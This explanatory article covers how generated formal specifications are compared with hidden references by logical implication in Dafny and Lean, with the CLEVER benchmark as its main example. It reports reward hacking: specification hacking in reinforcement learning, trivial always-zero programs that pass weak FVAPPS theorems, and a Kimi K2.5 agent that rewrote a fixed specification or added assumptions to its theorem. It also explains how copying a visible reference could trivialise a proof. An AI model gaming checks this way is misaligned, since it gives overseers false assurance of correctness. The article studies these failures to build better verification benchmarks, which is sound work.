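# Comparing generated specifications with reference specifications by logical implication and equivalence

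## Why a proof is only as good as the specification it proves

Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking the proof, that a program meets its *specification*, a precise written statement of what the program must do. Programmers usually rely on tests instead, running the program on chosen inputs and looking at the outputs. Tests are easy to run and catch many mistakes, but they check only the chosen inputs, whereas a proof covers every input. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that a program that fails on one input in ten thousand still has about a 90% chance of passing a thousand randomly drawn tests. They also note that the binary search in Java's standard library contained an overflow bug for nearly a decade because no test used an array large enough to trigger it.

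Formally verifying software used to take a prohibitive amount of work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites the seL4 operating-system kernel, whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. He expects language models to reduce that work sharply, because they can guess at proofs freely while the checker rejects every invalid one. The difficulty then moves to the specification, because a valid proof shows only that the program meets its specification, not that the specification captures what anyone wanted.

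### Preconditions and postconditions

A specification usually has two parts. The *precondition*, P, is what the inputs must satisfy before the program is required to behave correctly. The *postcondition*, Q, is the relation that must hold between input and output. The following example is a method that computes the change due to a customer. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

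```
method Change(paid: int, price: int) returns (due: int)
  requires price <= paid
  ensures 0 <= due
  ensures price + due == paid
{ due := paid - price; }
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the customer has handed over at least the price. The two `ensures` lines form the postcondition that the change is not negative and that price and change add up to the sum paid. Only the last line is the program itself, or *implementation*. Without the `requires` line, Dafny rejects the method, because a customer who pays 5 for something that costs 7 would get −2 back.

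Dafny's tutorial, *Getting Started with Dafny*, shows the effect of a weak postcondition. Its example is a method that correctly computes the absolute value of a number, but its postcondition states only that the result is non-negative. When another method calls it on 3, Dafny cannot prove that the result is 3, because it verifies calls using only the method's specification, not its body. A body that returns 0 for every input would also satisfy this postcondition.

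### How Dafny and Lean check a program

Dafny turns a method and its specification into *proof obligations*, logical formulas that must hold for all inputs. For the change method, the main obligation is that if price ≤ paid, then 0 ≤ paid − price and price + (paid − price) = paid. Dafny passes these formulas to an SMT solver, a program that tries to decide automatically whether a logical formula can be satisfied. The solver looks for values that violate the obligation, and if it can show that none exist, the obligation holds. It may also stop without deciding. According to the tutorial, verification can fail because the code conflicts with its specification or because the tool cannot prove a true claim, and it can be hard to tell which. Programs with loops also need annotations called *loop invariants*, which state facts that stay true on every pass through the loop. Ma, Zhang and colleagues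 (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, call writing these and similar annotations the bottleneck in practice.

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The program is a function, the specification is a theorem about that function, and a person or a model has to write the proof. Most proofs consist of *tactics*, commands that advance the argument a step at a time. According to Lean's reference manual, each tactic produces a proof term in Lean's core logic, and a minimal kernel does nothing but check these terms, so a bug in a tactic cannot let a false theorem through. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by Lean's creator, recommends a kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely. Ma and colleagues train models on Dafny's reports of which obligations failed and where, so the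 essay goes too far when it claims that push-button solvers return only a pass or fail, from which a model can learn nothing.

Automation seems to make proving easier. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave off-the-shelf models formal specifications and asked for verified programs. The models succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The two task sets only partly overlap, so the gap reflects differences in the difficulty of the problems as well as the languages.

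Neither tool can check whether the specification is the right one. Lean's manual separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and it describes increasingly strict checks for the first. The strictest, for proofs from a possibly malicious source, builds the proof in a sandbox and compares the proved statement with a trusted copy. The manual notes that even this check assumes the trusted statement contains no errors.

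### When the model writes the specification too

A verified program consists of an implementation, a specification and a proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, describes verified code generation as producing all three. Many set-ups require only some of these. In the work of Bursuc and colleagues, the specification comes with the task, and the model writes only the code and the proof. Supplying the specification makes tampering easy to guard against. Ma and colleagues extract the specification from the model's submission and require it to match the original exactly. A program that verifies against an altered specification scores below an unfinished proof that leaves the specification unchanged.

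Somebody still has to write the specification, though, and the obvious way to save that work is to have the model write it from a plain-language description of the task. The model then has no original specification to match, so it can write one that makes its own proof easy. The change method shows both ways of doing this.

- **Weaken the postcondition.** Delete the line `ensures price + due == paid`. The remaining promise is that the change is not negative, and the one-line body `due := 0` verifies. The shop keeps the customer's money.
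- **Strengthen the precondition.** Leave both `ensures` lines alone and replace the `requires` line with `requires price == paid`. The body `due := 0` verifies again, because the method now has to work only for customers who pay the exact amount.

In the extreme cases, any program meets the specification, because `ensures true` places no requirement on the output and `requires false` allows no input. A specification with `requires false` is *vacuous*, meaning that it holds only because no input can satisfy its precondition.

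Misleading specifications can arise without any intention to deceive. *SpecRL* (2026), a method that trains models to write specifications for existing code, gives zero reward to annotations such as `ensures true` and `requires false`, because a vacuous specification that verifies could otherwise score higher than a serious attempt that fails, and training pushes a model towards whatever scores well. This filter catches the crudest cases, but it might not catch the two altered versions of the change method, which look like ordinary specifications and contain true statements about the program.

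Amrollahi and colleagues argue that a specification that misses the intent is the only weakness in proof-based evaluation that matters in practice. The only other way a model can cheat a proof checker is through a bug in the kernel, and they regard such bugs as rare over decades of use.

### An election that costs nothing

One example comes from FVAPPS, a benchmark of programming problems with theorems to prove in Lean. In an election with n voters, voter i has a price pᵢ and a threshold mᵢ. A candidate can pay the voter pᵢ coins, or wait until mᵢ other voters have joined, after which voter i joins for free. The task is to compute the smallest sum that wins every vote. This is difficult because buying one vote can lead other voters to join, who in turn bring in more.

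The benchmark requires a solution to satisfy four theorems. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *CLEVER* that a program that ignores its input and returns 0 satisfies all four.

| What the theorem states | Why a constant 0 satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The cost is at least 0 | The output is a natural number, so this holds of any program |
| The cost is at most the sum of all prices | 0 is at most any such sum |
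| If every threshold is 0, the cost is 0 | The program returns 0 |
| One voter with threshold 0 and price 5 costs 0 | The program returns 0 |

The four theorems reduce to two, because the first follows from the output type and the last is a single instance of the third. None of them requires the answer to be above 0. If there is one voter, with threshold 1 and price 5, the right answer is 5, because there is no other voter to bring this one along. A program that always returns 0 gets this case wrong, yet all four theorems about it have machine-checked proofs. A full specification would state that the returned sum is enough to win every voter and that no smaller sum is.

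Writing a program that actually solves the problem and proving it correct is also far more work. In *Proving the Coding Interview* (Dougherty and Mehta, 2025), the paper that introduced FVAPPS, a person worked on this problem for ten hours and finished the function but none of the proofs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, also wrote the function, then spent a hundred rounds on the second theorem, the upper bound, without proving it. For the constant program, the proof of that theorem only cites a library fact, that zero is no larger than any natural number.

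Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the benchmark's thin theorems. Dougherty and Mehta started from APPS, a collection of programming puzzles with Python solutions and a few test cases each, and had the model process it in stages. After a clean-up stage, the model wrote property-based tests in Python, which check a general property on many generated inputs. It then turned those properties into Lean theorems without proofs, and Lean confirmed that the statements were well-formed. These three stages yielded 4,715 problems. A fourth stage kept the 2,089 for which the model could also write a Lean solution that passed the unit tests. The fifth tested the theorems against that solution on generated inputs and dropped any that looked false, which left 1,083.

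The filters remove theorems that are malformed or false of a correct program, but none removes a theorem for also being true of wrong programs. A weak theorem is, if anything, more likely to pass. Dougherty and Mehta acknowledge that their theorems may be vacuous in some form or fail to cover the desired properties. Their results suggest that the election problem is not unusual. They sorted the theorems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had proved, looking at the first two in each of 100 problems, and placed ten under "non-negativity of Nat", the same empty claim as the first row of the table, and nine under "actually nontrivial". Some FVAPPS problems also have unit tests, and a test with a non-zero answer would expose the constant program. But unit tests check only sampled inputs, which the theorems were supposed to improve on.

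Thakur and colleagues wrote their always-zero program as an illustration, but models in training find such weaknesses in specifications without being shown them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded models for Dafny programs that verified against specifications derived from APPS. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but inspection showed that part of the gain came from programs that exploited weak specifications instead of solving the problem, which Tan calls specification hacking. After Tan filtered out the vulnerable tasks and let models revise over several turns, the verified pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because both the tasks and the training method changed between the two runs, the difference does not measure how much of the first result was spurious. Among the specifications they inspected by hand,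 Bursuc and colleagues also found a handful that allowed trivial solutions, some because of careless machine translation and others because the human-written original was incomplete.

### A hidden reference, compared by proof

One remedy is to compare the model's specification with an independent one. A person writes a *reference specification* for the task and keeps it hidden. The model writes its own, the *generated specification*, from the plain-language description alone. The model or an automatic tool must then prove that the two are equivalent, or at least that the generated one is as strong as the reference, meaning roughly that every program that meets the generated specification also meets the reference. The four election theorems would fail this test, because the always-zero program meets them but does not meet a complete reference. The reference is hidden because a model that could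 read it could copy it, and the test would no longer show whether the model understood the task. CLEVER, the benchmark of Thakur and colleagues, works this way, with hand-written Lean specifications for 161 problems.

Comparing the two texts is unreliable because one requirement can be worded in many ways. In the change method, the single line `ensures due == paid - price` can replace both `ensures` lines with no change in meaning, because adding the price to both sides gives the required sum and the precondition guarantees that the result is not negative. The Dafny tutorial likewise gives two different postconditions for the absolute value, one with three clauses and one with a single clause, that specify the same function. Thakur and colleagues even phrase some references so as to hide the answer. Their specification for adding two numbers states that the result minus x minus y equals 0,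 where a model naturally writes that the result equals x + y. Requiring an exact text match would reject correct specifications in all of these cases.

A looser measure of textual similarity does worse, because it can rank candidates in the wrong order. The version of the change method that lets the shop keep the money differs from the original by one deleted line, so it would score higher than the correct one-line version, which shares hardly any wording with the original postcondition.

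## What it means for one specification to be as strong as another

A useful comparison of specifications has to look at which programs meet each one, because wording is a poor guide. The stricter a specification is, the fewer programs meet it. Two specifications are *equivalent* if each is at least as strong as the other, so that the same programs meet both.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025), a benchmark of programming tasks in Lean, expresses these relations as inclusion between sets. Let φ be the set of programs that meet the reference specification and φ̂ the set of programs that meet the generated one. The generated specification is at least as strong as the reference if φ̂ ⊆ φ, and equivalent to it if φ̂ = φ. The stronger specification has the smaller set. Nobody can list all the programs in either set, so a proof needs the definition restated as a claim about inputs and outputs.

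### The largest element of a list

A reference specification in Dafny for finding the largest element of a non-empty list of natural numbers (including 0) could look like this.

```
method Largest(xs: seq<nat>) returns (m: nat)
  requires xs != []
  ensures m in xs
  ensures forall x :: x in xs ==> x <= m
```

The precondition P is that the list is not empty. The postcondition Q is that the result is in the list and no element of the list exceeds it. For the input [3, 1, 2], the only output from 0 to 9 that satisfies Q is 3.

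Suppose a model writes the same specification but omits `ensures m in xs`. The remaining postcondition allows every number from 3 up, which is seven of the ten outputs. A program that returns the sum of the list, 6, meets this specification but gets the task wrong.

Suppose the model keeps the precondition and writes a single postcondition requiring the result to be the smallest number that no element exceeds. For [3, 1, 2], the numbers that no element exceeds are 3, 4, 5 and so on, and the smallest is 3. The same reasoning works for every non-empty list, so this specification is equivalent to the reference.

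A model could also copy the postcondition exactly but narrow the precondition, so that the program has to work only for non-empty lists in ascending order. A program that returns the last element meets this specification. For [3, 1, 2] it returns 2, which the specification allows because it permits any output when the list is not in ascending order, and all ten outputs pass.

### The four implications

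Ye and colleagues compare two specifications part by part, using four implications. P and Q belong to the reference, P̂ and Q̂ belong to the generated specification, and each implication must hold for every input x and every output y.

- P(x) ⇒ P̂(x). The generated specification covers every input that the reference covers.
- P̂(x) ⇒ P(x). The generated specification covers no other inputs.
- P(x) ∧ Q̂(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y). On the inputs that the reference covers, the generated postcondition admits only outputs that the reference admits.
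- P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇒ Q̂(x, y). On the same inputs, the generated postcondition admits all the outputs that the reference admits.

A generated specification with precondition P̂ and postcondition Q̂ is at least as strong as a reference specification with precondition P and postcondition Q if P ⇒ P̂ and P ∧ Q̂ ⇒ Q. That is, the reference precondition implies the generated one, and whenever the reference precondition holds, the generated postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

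Preconditions and postconditions affect a specification's strength in opposite ways because they restrict different parties. A postcondition restricts what the program may return, so fewer programs meet a stricter one. A precondition restricts what the program's user may supply, so a stricter one makes the specification easier to meet. Morgan (1994), in *Programming from Specifications*, a textbook on deriving programs from specifications in small steps, explains both directions from the client's side. A client who wants some square root of a number is better off with a guarantee that the root will not be negative, which is a stronger postcondition. The client is also better off if the program works for all non-negative numbers, not just those up to some limit, which is a weaker precondition.

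The two implications are enough to make the generated specification at least as strong as the reference. Suppose a program meets the generated specification and runs on an input x that satisfies P. Because P ⇒ P̂, x also satisfies P̂, so the program must return an output y that satisfies Q̂. Now P(x) and Q̂(x, y) both hold, and P ∧ Q̂ ⇒ Q gives Q(x, y). The program is therefore correct by the reference on every input that the reference covers. The same argument with the roles exchanged uses P̂ ⇒ P and P ∧ Q ⇒ Q̂, so if all four implications hold, the specifications are equivalent.

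The table applies the four implications to the variants of the list example and to the two extreme postconditions, `ensures true` and `ensures false`. Each row uses the reference precondition unless otherwise noted.

| Generated specification | Outputs admitted for [3, 1, 2], of ten | P ⇒ P̂ | P̂ ⇒ P | P ∧ Q̂ ⇒ Q | P ∧ Q ⇒ Q̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is the smallest number that no element exceeds | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
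| No element exceeds the result | 7 | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| Reference postcondition, ascending lists only | 10 | **no** | yes | yes | yes |
| `ensures true` | 10 | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| `ensures false` | 0 | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

The version for ascending lists has a perfect postcondition, so a check that compared only postconditions would pass it.

Both postcondition implications include P on the left as an assumption, or *guard*. Without it, even the harmless rewording would fail the comparison. For the empty list, Q admits no output because the list contains no number, but the reworded postcondition admits 0, the smallest number that no element exceeds. This disagreement does not matter because neither specification covers the empty list, and the guard leaves such inputs out of the comparison.

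A single input can show that a generated specification is too weak, but not that two specifications are equivalent. If we delete the precondition from the earlier rewording, the program must also return 0 for the empty list, while the requirement for [3, 1, 2] stays the same. Every program that meets this version also meets the reference, but a program that returns 7 for the empty list can meet only the reference, so this version is strictly stronger. A one-way comparison accepts it, but a test for equivalence rejects it because P̂ ⇒ P fails.

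### Specifications that no program can meet

The reference admits exactly one output for each non-empty list, so a postcondition that is strictly stronger on one of these lists admits no output for it, and no program can meet it. The extreme case is `ensures false`, which is at least as strong as every postcondition because an implication with a false left-hand side is true, so P ∧ false ⇒ Q holds for every Q. In terms of program sets, no program meets `ensures false`, and the empty set is a subset of every set. Every postcondition implies `ensures true`, so `ensures true` is at least as weak as every postcondition.

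Morgan names the weakest and strongest specifications. *Abort* has precondition false and postcondition true, and it is the worst contract for a client because any program satisfies it. *Magic* has precondition true and postcondition false, and it is the best contract for a client, but no computer can execute it.

A test that only checks whether the generated specification is at least as strong as the reference will therefore pass `ensures false`. A reader would notice that line, but an ordinary slip can cause the same problem. Suppose the model copies both postconditions of the list example but omits `requires xs != []`. No program can meet this specification, because it would have to return an element of the empty list. Yet P ⇒ P̂ and P ∧ Q̂ ⇒ Q both hold, and the specification is exactly right on every non-empty list. Morgan's square-root example has the same problem if its precondition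 no longer excludes negative numbers, since they have no real square roots.

A one-way comparison needs a further condition to exclude these cases:

P̂(x) ⇒ there is some y such that Q̂(x, y)

The condition holds when every input that satisfies the generated precondition has at least one acceptable output. Morgan calls a specification with this property *feasible*. A specification with `ensures false` fails the condition on every input its precondition allows, and the specification with the forgotten precondition fails it only on the empty list.

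If the model also has to write a program and prove that it meets the generated specification, the program shows that the specification is feasible. It also shows that the specification is computable, which is a stronger property, because no program can meet some feasible specifications. For example, a specification could require the output 1 if the program supplied as input eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Every input has a correct output, but no program can compute it for all inputs. If the test covers only specifications, the model doesn't have to produce a program, so the test's designers have to add the feasibility condition themselves.

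A test for equivalence does not normally need the extra condition, because `ensures false` fails P ∧ Q ⇒ Q̂ and the specification without its precondition fails P̂ ⇒ P. The exception is when no program can meet the reference, since an impossible generated specification can then be equivalent to it.

### The same rules before language models

The logic behind these comparisons goes back to *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969), which gives rules for proving properties of programs. Two of them are the *rules of consequence*. If a program guarantees a result, it also guarantees everything that result logically implies. If a condition on the inputs is enough to guarantee a result, so is any condition that implies it.

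Suppose someone has proved that a program meets P̂ and Q̂. If P implies P̂, the rule for inputs lets us replace P̂ with P, and if Q̂ implies Q, the rule for results lets us replace Q̂ with Q. This proves that the program meets the reference without examining its code again. The two implications need to be proved only once to cover every program that meets the generated specification.

Hoare's rules describe a program's results only if it finishes, so a program that loops forever meets every postcondition, including `ensures false`. The claim that no program meets `ensures false` therefore holds only where programs must terminate. It holds in Dafny and Lean, which normally require a proof of termination.

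In *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), Liskov and Wing applied the same idea to object-oriented programming. They wanted to know when an object of one type can replace an object of another without breaking the program that uses it. One of their examples compares a bag, whose `get` method removes an arbitrary element, with a stack, whose `pop` method removes the element added last. A program written for a bag must work whichever element comes out, so it will also work with a stack. The reverse can fail, because a program written for a stack may rely on the order.

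Liskov and Wing require the precondition of the original method to imply that of its replacement, so every call that was legal before is still legal. They also require the replacement's postcondition to imply the original's, so everything the program could rely on after a call is still true. If the original has the reference specification and the replacement has the generated one, these conditions are P ⇒ P̂ and Q̂ ⇒ Q. Their full definition also covers requirements that do not arise when specifying a single function, such as properties of an object that must stay true throughout its life.

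The specification of `pop` is strictly stronger than that of `get`, but a program can still meet it because `get` leaves open which element to remove. The list example leaves no such choice. A one-way comparison accepts a generated specification that, like `pop`, fixes a choice that the reference leaves open, but an equivalence test rejects it.

*Specification Matching of Software Components* (Zaremski and Wing, 1997) is the closest ancestor of today's benchmarks. Zaremski and Wing wanted to let programmers search a library of functions by behaviour. The programmer writes a specification as a query, and a tool looks for library functions whose specifications match it. Searching by type alone leaves too many candidates. In the C mathematics library, for example, 31 of 47 functions take one floating-point number and return another. Zaremski and Wing defined several degrees of match. In the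 table, the query corresponds to the reference specification, and the library function's specification corresponds to the generated one.

| Match | Condition | Relation to the four implications |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pre/post | (P ⇔ P̂) ∧ (Q̂ ⇔ Q) | All four, but without the guard P on the postconditions |
| Plug-in | (P ⇒ P̂) ∧ (Q̂ ⇒ Q) | The two that make a specification at least as strong, without the guard |
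| Guarded plug-in | (P ⇒ P̂) ∧ (P̂ ∧ Q̂ ⇒ Q) | The same two, with P̂ as the guard in place of P |
| Exact predicate | (P̂ ⇒ Q̂) ⇔ (P ⇒ Q) | Follows from all four, but can hold when one of them fails |

A library function that returns the empty container exactly matches a query for a function that returns a container of size 0. The plug-in match is looser. For example, the function that pushes an element onto a stack matches a query for a function that takes a container of fewer than 50 elements and returns one that is one element larger, because the push function works for containers of any size and its postcondition specifies exactly which stack results.

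The plug-in match also misses functions it should find. For example, a query for a function that makes a non-empty container one element smaller does not match the stack's `pop`. Both preconditions exclude the empty stack, but the postcondition of `pop` is undefined for it, so the implication between the postconditions fails in that case. Zaremski and Wing added the guarded match for this reason.

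They used the library function's own precondition as the guard, which corresponds to P̂, whereas Ye and colleagues use P. The choice matters for the version of the list example that returns 0 for the empty list. Its precondition accepts every list, so guarding with P̂ keeps the empty list in the comparison. For that input, Q̂ allows 0 and Q allows no result, so the guarded plug-in match fails, even though every program that meets this version also meets the reference. The reference's precondition, P, is the better guard for judging generated specifications, because what a program does on inputs outside the task cannot make it wrong.

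The exact predicate match compares each specification as a single statement that if the precondition holds, then so does the postcondition. Suppose a model writes no `requires` line for the list example and instead writes the postcondition "if the list is not empty, the result is in it and no element exceeds the result." Any program that returns some number for the empty list meets either both specifications or neither. The exact predicate match accepts the pair, but P̂ ⇒ P fails because the generated specification has no precondition that excludes the empty list. The four implications together are therefore sufficient for equivalence but not necessary, and a test that compares preconditions separately can reject a correct specification because the model put a condition in a different place.

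Zaremski and Wing proved their matches with the Larch Prover, a proof assistant. Eleven of the matches implied the others in their examples. The prover proved four of the eleven without help. Three needed a person to choose the proof strategy, and four needed additional facts, such as that a container is not empty after an insertion. Zaremski and Wing warned that a match may still hold when the prover finds no proof, and suggested that the tool also try to prove that the match is false.

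### Opposite meanings of "sound" and "complete"

Papers on generated specifications often use the words *sound* and *complete*, but they disagree on which word means what. For Ye and colleagues, a generated specification is sound if it is at least as strong as the reference, so that only correct programs meet it, and complete if every correct program meets it. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) uses the words the other way round. Lahiri calls a postcondition sound if it admits the correct output in every test case, and measures its completeness by the share of deliberately altered outputs it rejects. The list specification without `m in xs` is therefore complete but not sound in Ye and colleagues' usage, and sound but not complete in Lahiri's.

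Both usages make sense. Ye and colleagues treat a specification as a filter, which fails if it accepts wrong programs, while Lahiri treats it as a statement about the correct output, which fails if it is false. "At least as strong as the reference" avoids the confusion because it states the direction of the comparison.

Lahiri's measure also separates some specifications that the implications do not. `ensures true` and the specification without `m in xs` have identical rows in the table of implications, although the first requires nothing and the second requires half of what it should. If the altered outputs for [3, 1, 2] are the nine wrong outputs from 0 to 9, the specification without `m in xs` rejects 0, 1 and 2 and scores a third, while `ensures true` scores zero. Lahiri objects to testing for equivalence with a hidden reference because such a test cannot distinguish an empty specification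 from a strong but incomplete one. This objection matters when measuring how much a model has improved, but much less when deciding whether to trust a proof, because wrong programs can meet both specifications.

People make the same mistake when they judge specifications by eye. Lahiri ran his measure on 64 Dafny specifications from a collection that reviewers had labelled by hand, and found at least three labelled strong that were too weak. One was for a function that computes the largest difference between any two elements of a list. Its postcondition requires the result to be at least as large as every such difference, but does not require any pair of elements to differ by that much.

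## Proving equivalence to a hidden reference in Lean: the CLEVER benchmark

CLEVER requires a machine-checked proof that the generated specification is fully equivalent to the reference. Thakur and colleagues rewrote for Lean 161 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a 2021 collection of short Python problems with plain-language descriptions. They left out problems 22 and 137 because both depend on mixing data types in ways that Python allows and Lean does not. They left out problem 162, which asks for an MD5 hash, because they found no popular Lean library for it and any specification would have had to spell out the whole computation.

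### Four steps

According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, each problem is a Lean file that contains the plain-language description, the reference specification (`problem_spec`), an empty `generated_spec`, an empty program, and two theorems without proofs. The keyword `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for anything missing, marks each gap. The model fills the gaps in four steps.

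1. It reads the plain-language description and writes `generated_spec`.
2. It proves that `generated_spec` is equivalent to `problem_spec`.
3. It writes the program.
4. It proves that the program meets `problem_spec`.

Thakur and colleagues call the first two steps specification certification and the last two implementation certification. A model solves a problem end to end only if Lean accepts both proofs and neither contains `sorry`.

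In the published procedure, the model repeats each step until Lean accepts the output, then uses the remaining time for the next step. Step 1 therefore ends with the first specification that compiles, meaning that Lean can parse it and its types fit together. A specification can compile and still be wrong, so the model may start step 2 with one that cannot be proved equivalent to the reference.

### When the reference becomes visible

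The reference first appears in step 2. Nobody can prove two specifications equivalent without seeing both, so the secrecy has to end there.

If the model could still edit its own specification after seeing the reference, it could replace that specification with a copy of the reference. The theorem would then state that a specification is equivalent to itself, which takes one line to prove. Lean would accept the proof, because it doesn't check when the specifications were written. A smaller edit would also undermine the test. A model whose proof gets stuck on the empty list could look up how the reference treats that case and add the same clause, and the benchmark would credit it for a decision it had copied.

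The specification must therefore be final before step 2 begins. In the published procedure, step 1 passes on a finished specification, and retries in step 2 change only the proof. Agents that can edit the whole file need a stricter safeguard. In early runs by Sosso and colleagues, an agent built on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 sometimes rewrote a specification that was supposed to stay unchanged, or added an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. The researchers then added a check that restored the original text.

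The reference is hidden only in that the first prompt omits it. Thakur and colleagues posted the references online with the rest of the dataset, so a model trained on more recent web pages may already have seen them.

The CLEVER paper describes step 3 inconsistently. In the published procedure, the model receives the description and its own specification, but the published prompts include the reference specification and test cases. By step 4, the model sees the reference in either version. With the published prompts, the second half of the benchmark therefore tests whether a model can write and verify a program for a formal specification it has been given. Only step 1 tests whether it can turn the description into a formal specification unaided.

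### The equivalence theorem

For a program with one input, the theorem has this form:

```
theorem spec_isomorphism :
  ∀ impl,
    (∀ x, problem_spec impl x) ↔
    (∀ x, generated_spec impl x)
```

The sign ∀ means "for all" and ↔ means "if and only if". The theorem therefore means that, for every program `impl`, `impl` meets the reference on every input if and only if it meets the generated specification on every input. Thakur and colleagues call this relation isomorphism, hence the theorem's name.

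This is the definition by sets of programs, written directly in Lean. CLEVER does not need the four implications because a Lean program is an ordinary mathematical function, and a theorem can range over all functions of a given type. Strictly, `impl` also ranges over functions that no computer could calculate.

A CLEVER specification is a single statement that combines the precondition and postcondition, and the prompt tells the model to write any precondition as the "if" part of an implication. It therefore makes no difference whether the model counts a condition as part of the precondition or the postcondition. This avoids the problem in the list example, where moving the condition "the list is not empty" into the postcondition made a correct specification fail one of the four implications.

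Each side of the theorem also has its own "for all x", so a specification can refer to the program's output on several inputs. One example in Thakur and colleagues' prompts is the absolute value. Its reference requires, among other things, that the result is not negative, that `impl (-x)` equals `impl x`, and that the two outputs add up to 2x when x ≥ 0. Two equal numbers that add up to 2x must each be x, so the reference determines the function without stating the answer. A model would more naturally write that the result is x if x ≥ 0 and −x otherwise.

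These two specifications disagree on some individual inputs. For example, a function that returns 3 for the input 3 and 5 for the input −3 satisfies the natural specification at input 3, because that specification looks only at the output for 3. It violates the reference there, because the reference requires the two outputs to be equal. The specifications are still equivalent, because the function violates the natural one at −3 and so meets neither on every input. A theorem that compared them one input at a time would be false for this pair. The drawback of the more permissive form is that any two specifications also count as equivalent if no program can meet either of them.

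For the absolute value example, one prompt contains a failed attempt to prove that the generated specification implies the reference. The proof had established the value of `impl x` for a negative x, but a linear arithmetic tactic then failed because the goal also involved `impl (-x)`. The next step in the example applies the generated specification again, to −x. An attempt without this step fails even though the specifications are equivalent.

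### Problem 53: adding two integers

Problem 53 asks for the sum of two integers, x and y. These are the reference and a specification that a model wrote:

```
def problem_spec (impl : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
  let spec (res : Int) := res - x - y = 0
  ∃ result, impl x y = result ∧ spec result

def generated_spec (impl : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
  impl x y = x + y
```

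`Int → Int → Int` is the type of a function that takes two integers and returns one, and `Prop` marks the definition as a statement that can be true or false. The last line of the reference requires that there exists (∃) a result that the program returns and that satisfies the equation above it.

The proof has one part for each direction of the "if and only if".

**From the reference to the generated specification.** If `impl` meets the reference, then `impl x y` − x − y = 0 for all integers x and y. Adding x and y to both sides gives the generated specification, `impl x y` = x + y. Lean's `linarith` tactic, which handles linear equations and inequalities, proves this step.

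**From the generated specification to the reference.** The hypothesis is now that `impl x y` = x + y for all x and y. For any given x and y, the goal is to find a result that the program returns and that leaves 0 when x and y are subtracted from it. That result must be `impl x y`. Replacing it with x + y turns the goal into (x + y) − x − y = 0, which the `ring` tactic proves by simplifying the algebra.

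The second part shows that the generated specification is at least as strong as the reference, so a specification that is too weak fails there. Suppose the model had written only that `impl x y` equals `impl y x`. Every function that adds its inputs satisfies this, so the first part could still be proved. But the function that always returns 0 satisfies it too, and for x = y = 1 the reference would require 0 − 1 − 1 to equal 0, so the second part cannot be proved.

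The first part fails when the generated specification is too strong. If the model had also required that the result never be negative, ordinary addition would satisfy the reference but violate the generated specification at x = y = −1.

The remaining two steps are easy here. The program is `x + y`, and a short proof shows that it meets the reference specification, again by simplifying (x + y) − x − y.

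### References that cannot be run

Thakur and colleagues avoided writing the reference for problem 53 as `result = x + y`, because a model that sees such a reference can copy its right-hand side as the program, which makes the proof trivial. In general, they write references as *non-computable* propositions, which Lean cannot settle simply by running them. A program can still meet such a specification, unlike the example in the previous section, which required deciding whether another program would ever stop.

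They illustrate the difference with two specifications of the Fibonacci numbers, the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The computable one has three cases. It requires the result to be 0 at position 0 and 1 at position 1, and from position 2 onwards it requires the result to be the sum of the program's own outputs for the two positions before. Replacing each of these requirements with an instruction to return that value gives a working recursive program. To prove it correct, Lean only has to compare each case of the program with the corresponding case of the specification. The non-computable version defines a relation between two numbers:

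```
inductive fibonacci_non_computable : ℕ → ℕ → Prop
| base0 : fibonacci_non_computable 0 0
| base1 : fibonacci_non_computable 1 1
| step : ∀ n f₁ f₂,
    fibonacci_non_computable n f₁ →
    fibonacci_non_computable (n + 1) f₂ →
    fibonacci_non_computable (n + 2) (f₁ + f₂)
```

The relation holds between n and f when f is the Fibonacci number at position n. The first two rules give the numbers at positions 0 and 1. The third gives the number at position n + 2 as the sum of the numbers at positions n and n + 1. Applying it repeatedly gives 1, 2, 3 and 5 at positions 2 to 5. No sequence of rules gives 6 at position 5, so the relation does not hold between 5 and 6. The reference requires the relation to hold between the program's input and its result.

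These rules are not a program, because they do not take a position and return a number. The proof also takes more work, since it has to show by induction on n that the rules yield whatever the program returns at each position. In the CLEVER experiment with problem 72, GPT-4o copied a computable reference as its program and immediately proved that the program matched it, but its proof against a non-computable version did not compile.

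The claim that the non-computable version leaks nothing is too strong. Its third rule still shows the sum of the two previous numbers, and a model that can read Lean can turn that rule back into a recursive program. The rewriting prevents a model from copying the text and proving the result by simplification. The label "non-computable" is also imprecise. For problem 53, Lean can easily evaluate whether res − x − y is 0 for given numbers, and the equation only avoids stating the answer outright.

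Avoiding computable definitions makes the references harder to write. Problem 160 asks for the value of an arithmetic expression given as a list such as 2, +, 3, \*, 4, −, 5. In Python, the built-in function `eval` computes this. For Lean, Thakur and colleagues wrote one relation for single operations, another for multiplication and division, and a third for addition and subtraction. Sosso and colleagues later found the helper definitions for this problem faulty.

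It probably makes the equivalence proofs harder too. A model that writes the natural recursive specification of the Fibonacci numbers has to prove by induction that this specification matches the rules before it writes any program.

### Why the program has to meet the reference

In step 4, the model must prove its program correct against the reference specification, even though it has written its own by step 3. Thakur and colleagues chose this so that the program score would not depend on whether the model's specification was correct. If programs were checked against the model's own specification, one that always returns 0 could earn credit in problem 53 when that specification required only that `impl x y` equals `impl y x`.

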